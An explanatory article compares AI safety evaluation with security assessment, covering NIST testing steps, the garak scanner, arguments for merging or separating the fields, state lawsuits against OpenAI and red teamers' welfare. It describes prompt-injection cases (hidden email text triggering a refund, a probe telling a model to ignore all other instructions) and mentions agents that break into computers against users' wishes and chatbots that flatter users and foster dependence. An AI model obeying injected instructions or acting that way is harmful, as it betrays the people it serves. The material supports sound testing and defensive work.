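# Safety Evaluation and Security Assessment of Language Models

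## Two kinds of testing for language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. Companies build chatbots, search tools and office assistants on these models, and the people who test them come from two fields, AI research and computer security. AI researchers run *safety evaluations* to test whether a model's behaviour may harm its users or others, even when nobody is attacking it. Security specialists run *security assessments* to find and rank the ways an attacker could compromise a system, its data or its functions. The two fields differ in their methods and in what they count as a result, but they now often examine the same product.

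A retailer's support assistant might read customers' emails, look up their order records and issue refunds. Researchers call this kind of system an *agent*, a language model with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text.

A customer complains about a late parcel and the assistant replies with insults, which are harmful content. Over several months, it also grants refunds more readily to one ethnic group than to another for the same complaint. This is *bias*, systematically different treatment of groups of people, and nobody could spot it from a single email. Another customer asks where her order is and receives a stranger's home address. This is *data leakage*, the disclosure of confidential data, whether from training, stored documents, hidden instructions or other users' sessions. A fraudster sends an email containing white text on a white background that tells the assistant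 to refund his last order in full, and the assistant complies. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, the use of instructions in a model's input to override what its operator intended. The injection is *indirect* when, as here, the instructions are inside a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while working. People disagree about which of these four failures are safety problems and which are security problems.

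### The steps of a security assessment

Security specialists traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that data and functions change only in ways that authorised people intend. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Disclosing the stranger's address breached confidentiality. The fraudster's refund breached integrity, because someone without authority caused money to leave the retailer's account. A rival who sent a hundred thousand long emails in an hour, so that real customers got no answer, would be attacking availability.

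The procedure for checking all this is much older than chatbots. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets it out for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Before testing starts, the assessors and the owner agree which systems are in scope and which are off limits, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If another company hosts part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing. The rules of engagement then authorise actions that the owner's policies normally forbid, such as launching attacks. These rules or an assessment plan also cover working hours, the handling of sensitive data and what to do if the testers discover a real intruder.

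For the retailer, the rules might let testers send any email to a copy of the assistant with invented customers, but forbid them to move real money. But Scarfone and colleagues point out that test copies usually differ from live systems, so testers who work on a copy can miss weaknesses in the live system.

Planning also includes what security specialists call a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what is worth protecting. The retailer's fraudster wants money and can reach only the support mailbox. A dishonest employee who can edit order records calls for a different test. If an owner wants both tests, the outside test usually comes first, because testers who have already seen the system from the inside know more than a real outsider would.

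The next step is scanning, in which automated tools list the machines on a network and the services they run, including versions, and compare these with databases of known *vulnerabilities*, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Scanners are fast but raise many false alarms. Manual testing is slower but can find new or obscure flaws that scanners miss. For the support assistant, the equivalent would be a list of every route by which outside text reaches the model and every tool the model can use.

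A scanner can only indicate that a weakness may exist. Testers confirm it by exploiting it, which is the main part of a *penetration test*, an authorised, scoped attempt to break into a system in order to list its weaknesses. Most such tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any one of them would, and testers use what they learn from one successful attack to look for further targets. SQL injection is a well-known attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web application, the application adds them to a database query without checking them, and the database runs them. The hidden line in the fraudster's email works similarly, but it uses plain English instead of database commands. A tester who sends such an email and sees the refund go through has confirmed the weakness.

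The assessors then discard false alarms, look for root causes and rate what remains. NIST's National Vulnerability Database scores publicly known flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability would be lost. Testers should tell the owner immediately about urgent findings, such as gaining administrator rights on a critical system, rather than wait for the final report. The report lists the weaknesses, gives each a risk rating and recommends repairs. A good recommendation also addresses the underlying cause. If a server lacked an update, for example, the company may need a better routine for installing updates. An outsider who finds a flaw without a contract customarily reports it privately to those who can fix it, with agreed terms for later publication,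 a practice called *coordinated disclosure*.

Finally, the owner makes the repairs and the testers try again. Scarfone and colleagues warn against rushing repairs during the assessment, since this bypasses the owner's normal controls on changes. They also warn that a clean result is limited evidence of security, because an assessment covers only one moment and its testers work to a timetable and avoid methods that might do damage, while real attackers have neither constraint.

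### The steps of a safety evaluation

Safety evaluation has no comparably old procedure. When NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". The draft divides the work into defining objectives and choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and offers advice to outside evaluators in particular. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document is mostly about testing models' capabilities and leaves out adversarial testing, but much of its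 advice applies equally to testing for harm.

Evaluators start with a list of harms. For each harm, they need a definition precise enough to apply to real outputs and a note of what they are leaving out. For example, "abusive reply" is too vague if evaluators can't tell whether it includes sarcasm.

Then they collect or write test prompts. An evaluator of the support assistant might use a thousand complaints, some polite and some furious. Some prompts will be ordinary requests, and others will be attempts to get around the model's *guardrails*, the training, filters or rules meant to stop it from producing or doing something forbidden. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. If the evaluators take their prompts from a public benchmark, they have to consider whether the model saw those prompts in training, which could inflate its score.

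The evaluators feed in the prompts and record the outputs. They may test the bare model or the finished assistant, including its filters and tools, and the results can differ.

A *detector* then decides whether each output counts as a failure. It can be a rule that searches for forbidden words, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), a second language model with written instructions, or a person. Automatic detectors can grade thousands of outputs, and the Network's document recommends checking their results against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can easily score. For example, swearing is much easier to score than bad advice about a faulty heater, though the bad advice probably matters more.

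The result is a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of prompts. When the prompts are attacks, this is usually called the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that a detector or judge counts as successful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls it a standard metric but gives reasons for caution. The rate may change from one session to the next, so the review suggests repeated runs. It also depends on whether the prompts suit the product. A banking chatbot should be tested with questions about banking, and products tested with different prompts are hard to compare.

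The detector's own mistakes also affect the figure, and readers cannot see them from the figure alone. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 1,000 replies are abusive. The detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 980 acceptable replies, which is about 10. It reports 26 failures, or 2.6 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent, and more than a third of the replies it flagged were acceptable.

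Testing for bias needs a different design because no single reply can show it. The evaluators could send the same 500 complaints twice, changing only the customer's name, and compare how often the assistant gives a refund. If it refunds 350 customers with one set of names and 310 with the other, the finding is the gap of 8 percentage points, even though each of the 1,000 decisions might look defensible by itself.

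### How the meaning of red teaming widened

*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs play the adversary, and both traditions now use the term. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traces the term's popularity in the United States to Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Security professionals borrowed the term for exercises in which a red team tried to get into a building or computer network as a real attacker would, while a blue team defended it. AI developers then took the term from computer security.

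In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red teaming competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a (fake) credit card number. Both tasks were called red teaming, although security specialists would recognise only the second as a test of confidentiality, and the first has no obvious attacker.

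CSET's article argues that people use the term "red teaming" both too narrowly and too broadly. Limiting it to clever prompting leaves out attackers who steal the model, tamper with its training data or plant a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. CSET adds that such prompting focuses more on safety than security, and cites experts who find it closer to stress-testing software than to a traditional red team exercise. People also apply the term to every kind of AI testing, which CSET considers often misleading. Srivastava and colleagues still use it broadly. Their review opens with cyber attacks, but also counts as red teaming any test of whether a system keeps to its line of business and its social, ethical and legal obligations. In language model work, the term now often means any deliberate attempt to draw out bad behaviour, so readers can't tell what the testers tried just from a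 company's statement that it "red-teamed" its model.

### The renaming of the government institutes

Governments have also changed where they draw the line between safety and security, for reasons that have little to do with test methods. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. When the institute launched in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social ones, according to eWeek. But Kyle said in the 2025 announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later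 a ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), cited a warning that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, which almost anyone would call a safety concern.

The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and the new center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". The international network of these institutes has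 also dropped "Safety" from its name.

"Security" in these announcements mostly means national security and protection from crime, which is not what a penetration tester means by it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is using the system as an ordinary user, not breaking into it, and the people in danger are third parties. A test of whether the chatbot would help him is therefore a safety evaluation, whatever the institute that runs it is called. The American task list also includes security assessment in the stricter sense, such as looking for backdoors in foreign models. Bias is the harm that Britain clearly dropped. Experts who spoke to Axios that month saw the same danger in a narrow, security-minded definition of safety. The retailer's unequal refunds would fall outside the British institute's declared focus, even if the evidence for them were strong.

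### Three views of how the two should fit together

One view is that safety tests belong inside security assessment, as more ways to find out how a system can fail and what needs repair. Another is that the two should stay separate because they address different questions and require different evidence and skills. The third is that a single assessment should treat safety and security as separate objectives, each with its own tests and verdict.

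## The case for making safety tests part of security assessment

A retailer that puts a support assistant online will probably pay security testers to check whether the assistant leaks addresses or obeys text hidden in emails. People who favour a single security assessment would have the same testers also check for insults and bad advice. The two fullest statements of this view are a piece of software, with a paper explaining the thinking behind it, and a position paper led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

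### A scanner for language models

The free tool garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) sends prompts to a language model and analyses the replies. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled it on Nmap, a network scanner from 1997 that sends small packets of data to machines and analyses the responses.

Derczynski and colleagues built their tool because known attacks were hard to reuse. Repeating a published attack usually meant getting the researchers' own code and reworking it. Interviews with people who attacked language models had shown that they learned their methods mainly from online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord. Many security teams also had no experience of building or training AI systems. Derczynski and colleagues wanted to give those teams something like Metasploit, a shared library of working exploits that security testers can run and add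 to.

If the retailer runs garak on its support assistant, a connector called the *generator* passes text to the assistant and brings back the reply. Garak can test anything that takes text and returns text, so the same test can run on a bare model or a finished product.

The *probe* supplies the attack. One probe sends part of a chat between two friends about old films, followed by an order to ignore all other instructions and print a particular sentence. A *buff* can change the prompt before it is sent, for instance by paraphrasing, lowercasing or encoding it. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, in which testers feed altered inputs to a program to see what breaks it. The *detector* then searches the reply for the sentence. When the researchers ran this probe on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model printed the sentence word for word and the detector recorded a hit.

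The sentence is a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker would want, such as a refund. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak collects several replies to each prompt (five by default in the current version). It reports a failure rate for each probe and saves the successful prompts in a "hit log". The log for GPT-3.5 Turbo had 11,426 entries.

### Slurs and prompt injection in the same scan

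The argument for merging the two fields rests on garak's choice of probes. One gives the model a sentence that breaks off partway through an ethnic slur and records whether the model completes it. Another prompts it to explain something false. A third removes words from passages in novels and newspapers and prompts the model to fill them in, because a model that does so correctly may have memorised the passage in training. Garak also includes probes for prompt injection. An AI researcher would call the slur a safety problem and a penetration tester would call the injection a security problem, but garak runs both tests in the same way and reports the results together.

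The hit log contains findings of different kinds. GPT-3.5 Turbo incorrectly answered that 7253 was not a prime number. When a prompt asked why radon was essential for bone formation, the model generated a false explanation about bone-building cells, though radon is a radioactive gas with no role in bone formation. It also wrote code for reading an encrypted password file.

Some hits are doubtful. One prompt began a sentence about Donald Trump's name for Senator Elizabeth Warren and stopped after "po". The model completed the word "Pocahontas", then added that many people regarded this use of the name as derogatory. The detector gave the reply the maximum score because it contained that word, although a human reader might well have let it pass. Derczynski and colleagues admit that detectors of this kind catch only failures that somebody has already described, and they call automatic detection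 a "severely challenging open problem".

The paper also shows how security methods can improve a safety test. A fixed list of provocative prompts becomes less useful because developers train their models on it. Derczynski and colleagues instead took GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on conversations in which human testers had provoked a chatbot into toxic replies. They then had it talk to seven models, adapting its next message to each reply, while a classifier checked for toxic language. It drew toxic replies from every model, at rates from 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an open model. These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier's quality is unknown. Still, this very simple attacker succeeded even against models whose developers had worked to prevent offensive language.

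According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool has since grown to more than 190 probes, which version 0.18.0 groups under headings such as jailbreaks, data leakage, harmful content, misinformation, and attacks on agents. In 2024 it did not cover weaknesses in the wider system, such as poor access controls, but NVIDIA now describes it as suitable for anything from a bare model to a full application with guardrails and tools. The probes carry labels from several outside lists, including a catalogue of ordinary software weaknesses and the EU's AI Act, and users can regroup the results by list.

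Companies also use it for both purposes. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial for the software company Red Hat, Aracan (2026) imagines a security team asking whether anyone has tested a new chatbot for jailbreaks, and suggests using garak to test it. Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming* lists the scanner as part of the company's "safety stack".

### Failure as a breach of policy

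A scanner with such varied probes needs a broad definition of security. Derczynski and colleagues start from a standard description of cybersecurity as protection against "malice, error, and mischance", of which only malice requires an attacker. They define the security of large language models (LLMs) as "the investigation of the failure modes of LLMs in use", together with their causes and remedies. This definition clearly covers a model insulting an ordinary customer.

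Another of garak's probes gives a good reason for security assessments to include errors that no attacker caused. Models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An AI researcher would classify this as a made-up fact, but a criminal who notices that a model keeps recommending the same invented package can publish malware under that name and wait for programmers to install it. A team might ignore the error until someone exploited it if it looked only for attackers, or underestimate the danger if it checked only factual accuracy.

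Derczynski and colleagues keep security assessment from covering everything a model does wrong by tying failure to policy, meaning what the operator has decided the system should and shouldn't do. They write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." Getting nasty text out of a model that has no rules against it "may be bad form", but they don't consider it a security issue. They draw on earlier work that describes an attack as a conflict between what an application's builder wants and what a user or an outside document tells the model to do. Testers can't tell whether there is a conflict unless they know what the builder wants. Swearing would be a failure in the retailer's assistant but perhaps not in a tool for crime novelists.

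This rule gives testers something definite to check outputs against, but it also lets the operator decide what counts as harm. If the retailer has never written a rule about equal treatment, its unequal refunds do not count as a failure, even though the customers who miss out lose just as much money. A safety evaluator who starts from a list of harms to people would count them anyway. The retailer should write a better policy, but identifying what is missing requires a standard outside the policy.

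Derczynski and colleagues also argue against using garak's results as a benchmark, because users choose their own probes and settings, attackers and defenders keep changing their methods, and a failure that matters in one product may not matter in another. They think red teaming should help people make decisions about a particular system, and that reducing it to success rates does not serve that purpose.

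The project has since moved partly away from this position. garak's *Calibration* explains that the tool now compares a target's pass rate with those of a "bag" of other recent models, so that users can tell whether a score is good. NVIDIA also supplies garak as a ready-made package for NeMo Evaluator, its general toolkit for evaluating models. Yet in garak's FAQ, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, and warn that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared. This warning is consistent with calibration, which compares different models on the same probe, but comparing models on the same prompts is also most of what a benchmark does.

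Other writers who treat safety failures as security findings are less wary of scores. Srivastava and colleagues treat the attack success rate as a measure of an application's "security posture". They sort every reply into two classes, "benign" and "jailbreak", so a rude reply and a leaked address would count the same.

### AI red teaming as a branch of an older field

garak shows that one tool can run both kinds of test. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, make the case that one profession should. They describe AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, in other words a speciality within the older field.

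Sinha and colleagues begin with how attackers behave. A fraudster who wants a retailer's money will take the easier route, whether that means fooling its language model or breaking into a badly protected database. They regard imitating an adversary as the defining feature of a red team, and testers who examine only the model, or only the software around it, are not imitating this one properly.

Their next premise is that most AI systems consist largely of ordinary software. A chatbot or a self-driving car has one or more models inside many layers of conventional code, and serious weaknesses often come from how these parts interact. One example from Microsoft's red team is a video-processing application that used generative AI and had a server-side request forgery flaw. This familiar web weakness lets an outsider make a server send requests that the outsider could not send directly. A tester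 who only typed prompts into the model would have had little reason to look for it.

Security testing is the older field, and its testers already have rules of engagement, threat models, coordinated disclosure and large, well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux. Sinha and colleagues find that AI red teams often lack all of these, and that most of their tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains. They argue that extending what already exists would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again.

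AI testers would probably gain most from threat modelling. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often leaves the attacker undefined and treats a small rise in the attack success rate as progress. With a proper threat model, researchers would have to ask whether the attacker could get the same information from a web search. The retailer's testers would also know to examine the refund tool before trying to make the assistant swear.

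The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a similar view in *AI Red Teaming*, which defines AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation" and places it within software testing and validation, a field with more than forty years of experience. The agency advises AI evaluators to avoid "reinventing the wheel".

Sinha and colleagues also point out that cyber red teams have absorbed new technologies before, including the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Each time, they applied their existing procedures and learned what was different about the new systems. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because stealing a customer list from a cloud service is still a breach of confidentiality, while an insulting reply from a language model doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sinha and colleagues themselves note that traditional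 cyber red teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. The field would have to change its idea of harm as well as its methods to cover language models fully.

Cars are a better precedent. Security researchers have developed simulators to estimate the risk of collisions after a cyber attack on a vehicle's communications. They therefore already consider injuries to people, though only injuries that result from an attack.

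Under the proposal, security teams would need to adopt tests that allow for a model's varying answers, and ways of searching for rare failures that nobody can predict by reading code. When an assessment covers harm to people, Sinha and colleagues advise consulting relevant experts, such as psychologists about effects on mental health and virologists or chemists about a model's potential to help with weapons. They also want protection for the testers, who may have to read disturbing material all day. Safety specialists would therefore still have plenty to do, but they would work within a security team's procedures.

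### What 168 papers show about practice

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the gap between the fields with a systematic review, written by largely the same team, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. The reviewers recorded which stages of an assessment each paper mentioned. All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None reported pre-engagement work, in which testers and owners agree on scope and rules, and none reported scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described a red team exploiting an AI component.

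A summary by the security vendor Adversa AI, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, adds that 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at direct prompt attacks and that 8 reported responsible disclosure. Both figures warrant some caution because the company has a commercial interest in the gap, and elsewhere on the same page it puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85 per cent.

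The contrast between 99 out of 99 and none out of 69 may come partly from how people label papers. A security researcher's paper about attacking a chatbot will probably be called a paper on AI red teaming. The missing stages also often have an innocent explanation. An academic who attacks an open model on her own computer has no outside owner to agree rules of engagement with. A company testing its own product may go through every stage and publish nothing.

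The little that is known about practice suggests a more mixed picture. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* sets out the threat model that Microsoft's red team uses for both safety and security. The review rarely found this sort of planning in AI papers. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, describes it as a combination of looking for cyber vulnerabilities, auditing algorithms for discrimination and identifying harmful outputs. Some security companies now also test AI components by attacking them. Group-IB sells such a service, but states that it does not assess whether an application's outputs are safe.

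The review is therefore good evidence that two groups of researchers publish separately, but weaker evidence about what working testers do. Some of the same researchers had already found, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), that significant questions remained about what AI red teaming means and how it relates to conventional red teaming. Group-IB's service also raises a problem for the proposal, because it shows that a security team can assess AI systems and still leave out safety.

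### Harms without an attacker

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI and conventional software are so fundamentally different that each needs testers who specialise in its problems. Some supporters of this view want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. They also fear that forcing AI red teaming into cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is still changing quickly.

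The reply is that the systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities even if they differ in kind themselves, and that adversaries do not distinguish between AI problems and software problems. Sinha and colleagues add that parts which are safe separately can be dangerous together, and that a secure system can contain an insecure part if the right controls surround it. For example, the retailer could require an employee to approve every refund above £50, which would limit the fraudster's gains however easily he fooled the model. Someone who tested the model alone would miss both the dangers that arise when parts are combined and the controls that could limit the harm.

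This reply is convincing for attacks. But the customer who complained about a late parcel and got insults back was not attacking anything, so an argument about what adversaries do doesn't apply to her case. At most, the argument shows that the people who test for attacks should work together, but it gives no reason for them to test for rudeness as well.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues partly fill this gap. They list psychological harm, unsafe content, the misuse of open models and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as risks beyond ordinary cybersecurity. They compare misalignment to insider threats, such as a disloyal employee, which again gives testers an adversary to imitate. Psychological harm may involve no adversary, and their advice to consult psychologists applies only if the assessment's goals include such risks. The owner has a large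 say in those goals. If owners and testers then rank risks by what an attacker is likely to exploit, as the paper recommends, a rude reply to an honest customer could easily be ranked last or left out.

One solution would be to broaden red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as an exercise in critical thinking that should extend to how an organisation governs a system and the assumptions behind its design. Such a red team might ask whether the assistant should decide on refunds at all, even if no one attacks it. But the paper also calls red teaming only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security require, so it gives little support for treating every safety test as red teaming.

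Bias is the hardest case for both works. Sinha and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks. garak includes prompts on discrimination, but these test how a model responds to a discriminatory request, and its detectors check each response separately, so it would miss the retailer's unequal refunds. A security team could add a test that compares sets of names, but it would have to borrow the design from safety evaluation. The result would be a difference between groups, with no attacker to describe and no single weakness to repair. Microsoft's red team works on both safety and security, yet one of its eight lessons is that "responsible AI" harms are "pervasive but difficult to measure".

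## The case for keeping safety and security evaluation apart

The retailer's assistant fails both when it insults an honest customer and when it lets someone steal a refund by email, but only the second failure involves someone who meant harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses this difference in intent to separate safety from security.

### Accidents and attacks

Lin and colleagues explain the boundary with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that may garble it. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. This catches errors caused by noise, which is a safety problem. It doesn't solve the security problem of Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and attaches a new checksum. For Bob to detect Eve's changes, Alice needs to attach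 a code that depends on a secret key known only to the two of them.

They define AI safety as a system's capacity "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. AI security is a system's capacity to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore requires something worth protecting, an adversary and a weakness the adversary can exploit. A driverless car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can protect its records well while treating some patients unfairly.

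The methods differ too. To prevent accidents, developers train models on people's judgements of their replies, filter content, set confidence thresholds and build in emergency shutdowns. To keep attackers out, they clean incoming text, restrict access, check training data for tampering and train models on hostile inputs. These aims can conflict. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. This is a good reason to measure safety and security separately.

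Misuse is hard to classify because a person can use a system to do harm without attacking it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 counts malicious use as a safety risk. Lin and colleagues prefer to divide misuse by intent. Under this division, it is a safety failure when a patient relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and a security failure when an attacker tricks a chatbot into bypassing its filters and writing malicious code.

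But many cases fall between these two. A man who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent probably intends harm, which suggests a security failure. Yet if the chatbot simply answers, he hasn't had to bypass any defence, and Lin and colleagues list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" as a safety goal for chatbots. A chemistry student might type the same question out of curiosity, and a tester would use one prompt for both cases.

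### Testing the criterion on a leaked address

The address leaked by the retailer's model is similarly hard to classify. If the model confused two order numbers when the customer asked about her parcel, nobody intended the disclosure. By these definitions it is then a safety failure, even though it breached confidentiality.

Suppose a fraudster had hidden a line in the order's delivery notes telling the assistant to include another customer's address in its reply. The disclosure would then be a security failure, even though the customer asked the same innocent question and got the same answer. A tester who sees only the conversation can't tell whether the failure was one of safety or security. Even a full record of what the model read may not be enough, because an instruction such as "always send full delivery details" could come from a fraudster or a careless warehouse employee.

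The criterion works fairly well for sorting tests, because testers know whether they are imitating customers with ordinary questions about parcels, to test for accidents, or attackers who hide instructions in emails. It is less useful for incidents, since investigators sometimes can't find out who did what. It doesn't sort weaknesses at all. If the assistant can look up any order for anyone, the same weakness allows both accidental disclosures and attacks, and the retailer can prevent both by limiting each lookup to the customer's own orders.

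Alice's message is another example of this, because the keyed code that detects Eve's changes also detects errors caused by noise. A strong defence against deliberate leaks will often prevent accidental ones too. But secret keys and access rules won't make the assistant polite to an angry customer, so the case for separation is stronger for harms like rudeness.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

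Recent lawsuits suggest how varied these harms may be. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that a harmful product was safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage violence and suicide, fed users' delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also allege that some models flatter users and imitate human emotion in ways that build dependence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

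If the allegations are true, a penetration tester could have examined many of these conversations and found nothing to report. A safety evaluator who judged one reply at a time might also have missed the dependence.

OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children, including safeguards meant to reduce teenagers' exposure to material about self-harm and violence. The states coordinated the eight suits, share counsel and use large identical passages, so the suits are not independent findings. Texas sued on 23 October, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. That suit may be partly political. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who is backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US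 Senate. The lawsuits show which kinds of harm the states consider serious enough to sue over, but not how common those harms are.

The eight states also mix safety and security claims. They complain that some guardrails are easy to get around and that "rogue" agents may commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Intent is a poor way to tell safety from security here. If an agent breaks into a computer against its user's wishes, the event is a safety failure for the developer, because no person intended the attack, but an ordinary break-in for the computer's owner.

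### Who can judge harm

A security tester can check whether a refund went through. Deciding whether a reply to a distressed customer was harmful takes a different kind of knowledge, and supporters of separation doubt that people trained to find exploits have it.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people with computer science backgrounds who create or reuse sets of hostile prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail, and the other two saw it as detecting offensive or contradictory replies.

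Many of the 22 researchers found it hard to say what counted as harm. One was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. A third researcher said that only professionals could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

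The interviews are good evidence that judging harm takes more than technical skill, but weaker evidence for separating safety from security. Most of the interviewees were academics, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues deliberately excluded projects on security exploits. The interviewees already worked on harmful replies rather than network break-ins and still had no chemists or psychologists to consult, so separation would not by itself bring in the missing experts.

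Expert advice may also not be enough. In *Organization Matters*, a study based on 17 interviews in China, an engineer describes a therapy chatbot that psychologists helped to develop. The psychologists understood therapy, but they did not foresee that standard psychological questionnaires would often confuse or annoy users when they came from a machine. The team shortened the questionnaires as a result.

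### The effect on testers

Safety evaluation can also harm the people who do it. A tester who spends all day getting a model to produce racist abuse might find it distressing, whereas one who gets a model to leak a made-up customer's address in a security test probably won't. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) similarly distinguishes red teamers who look for bugs from those who provoke prejudiced content, and predicts that the hazards will vary with working arrangements.

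Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, compare red teamers with content moderators, who review disturbing material for online platforms. Red teamers also help create such material. They may adopt the language of white supremacists, for example, to see whether a model will produce racist content. Some red teamers report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as evidence that a conversation with a machine could have this effect. Participants who gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real still showed physical signs of stress, though these were weaker when the learner communicated only by text. This evidence is indirect, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical research on red teamers themselves.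 Testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. But the interviews in *Organization Matters* suggest that the problem exists in some workplaces, and most of the companies concerned offered no formal psychological support.

The suggested remedies include warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to refuse a task. A security department could adopt all of these. Sinha and colleagues, who favour a single profession, also want protection for testers. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with testers' welfare. Pendse and colleagues note that organisations encourage or require red teamers to keep the vulnerabilities they find confidential. Confidentiality makes sense while a vulnerability can still be exploited, but it limits whom a distressed tester can talk to.

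### Whether a security focus crowds out bias

Supporters of separation also fear that security teams will neglect bias and everyday harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming has inherited a view of threats as malicious actors or unexpected queries, which often sidelines harms in a model's ordinary behaviour. They cite research in which language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. A tester searching for the most shocking reply could easily miss this pattern.

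Britain's decision to leave bias out of its renamed institute's focus seems to support the fear that security testing will displace bias testing, but the announcement does not show which tests stopped. To establish that this had happened, someone would have to compare the tests an institute or company ran before and after such a change.

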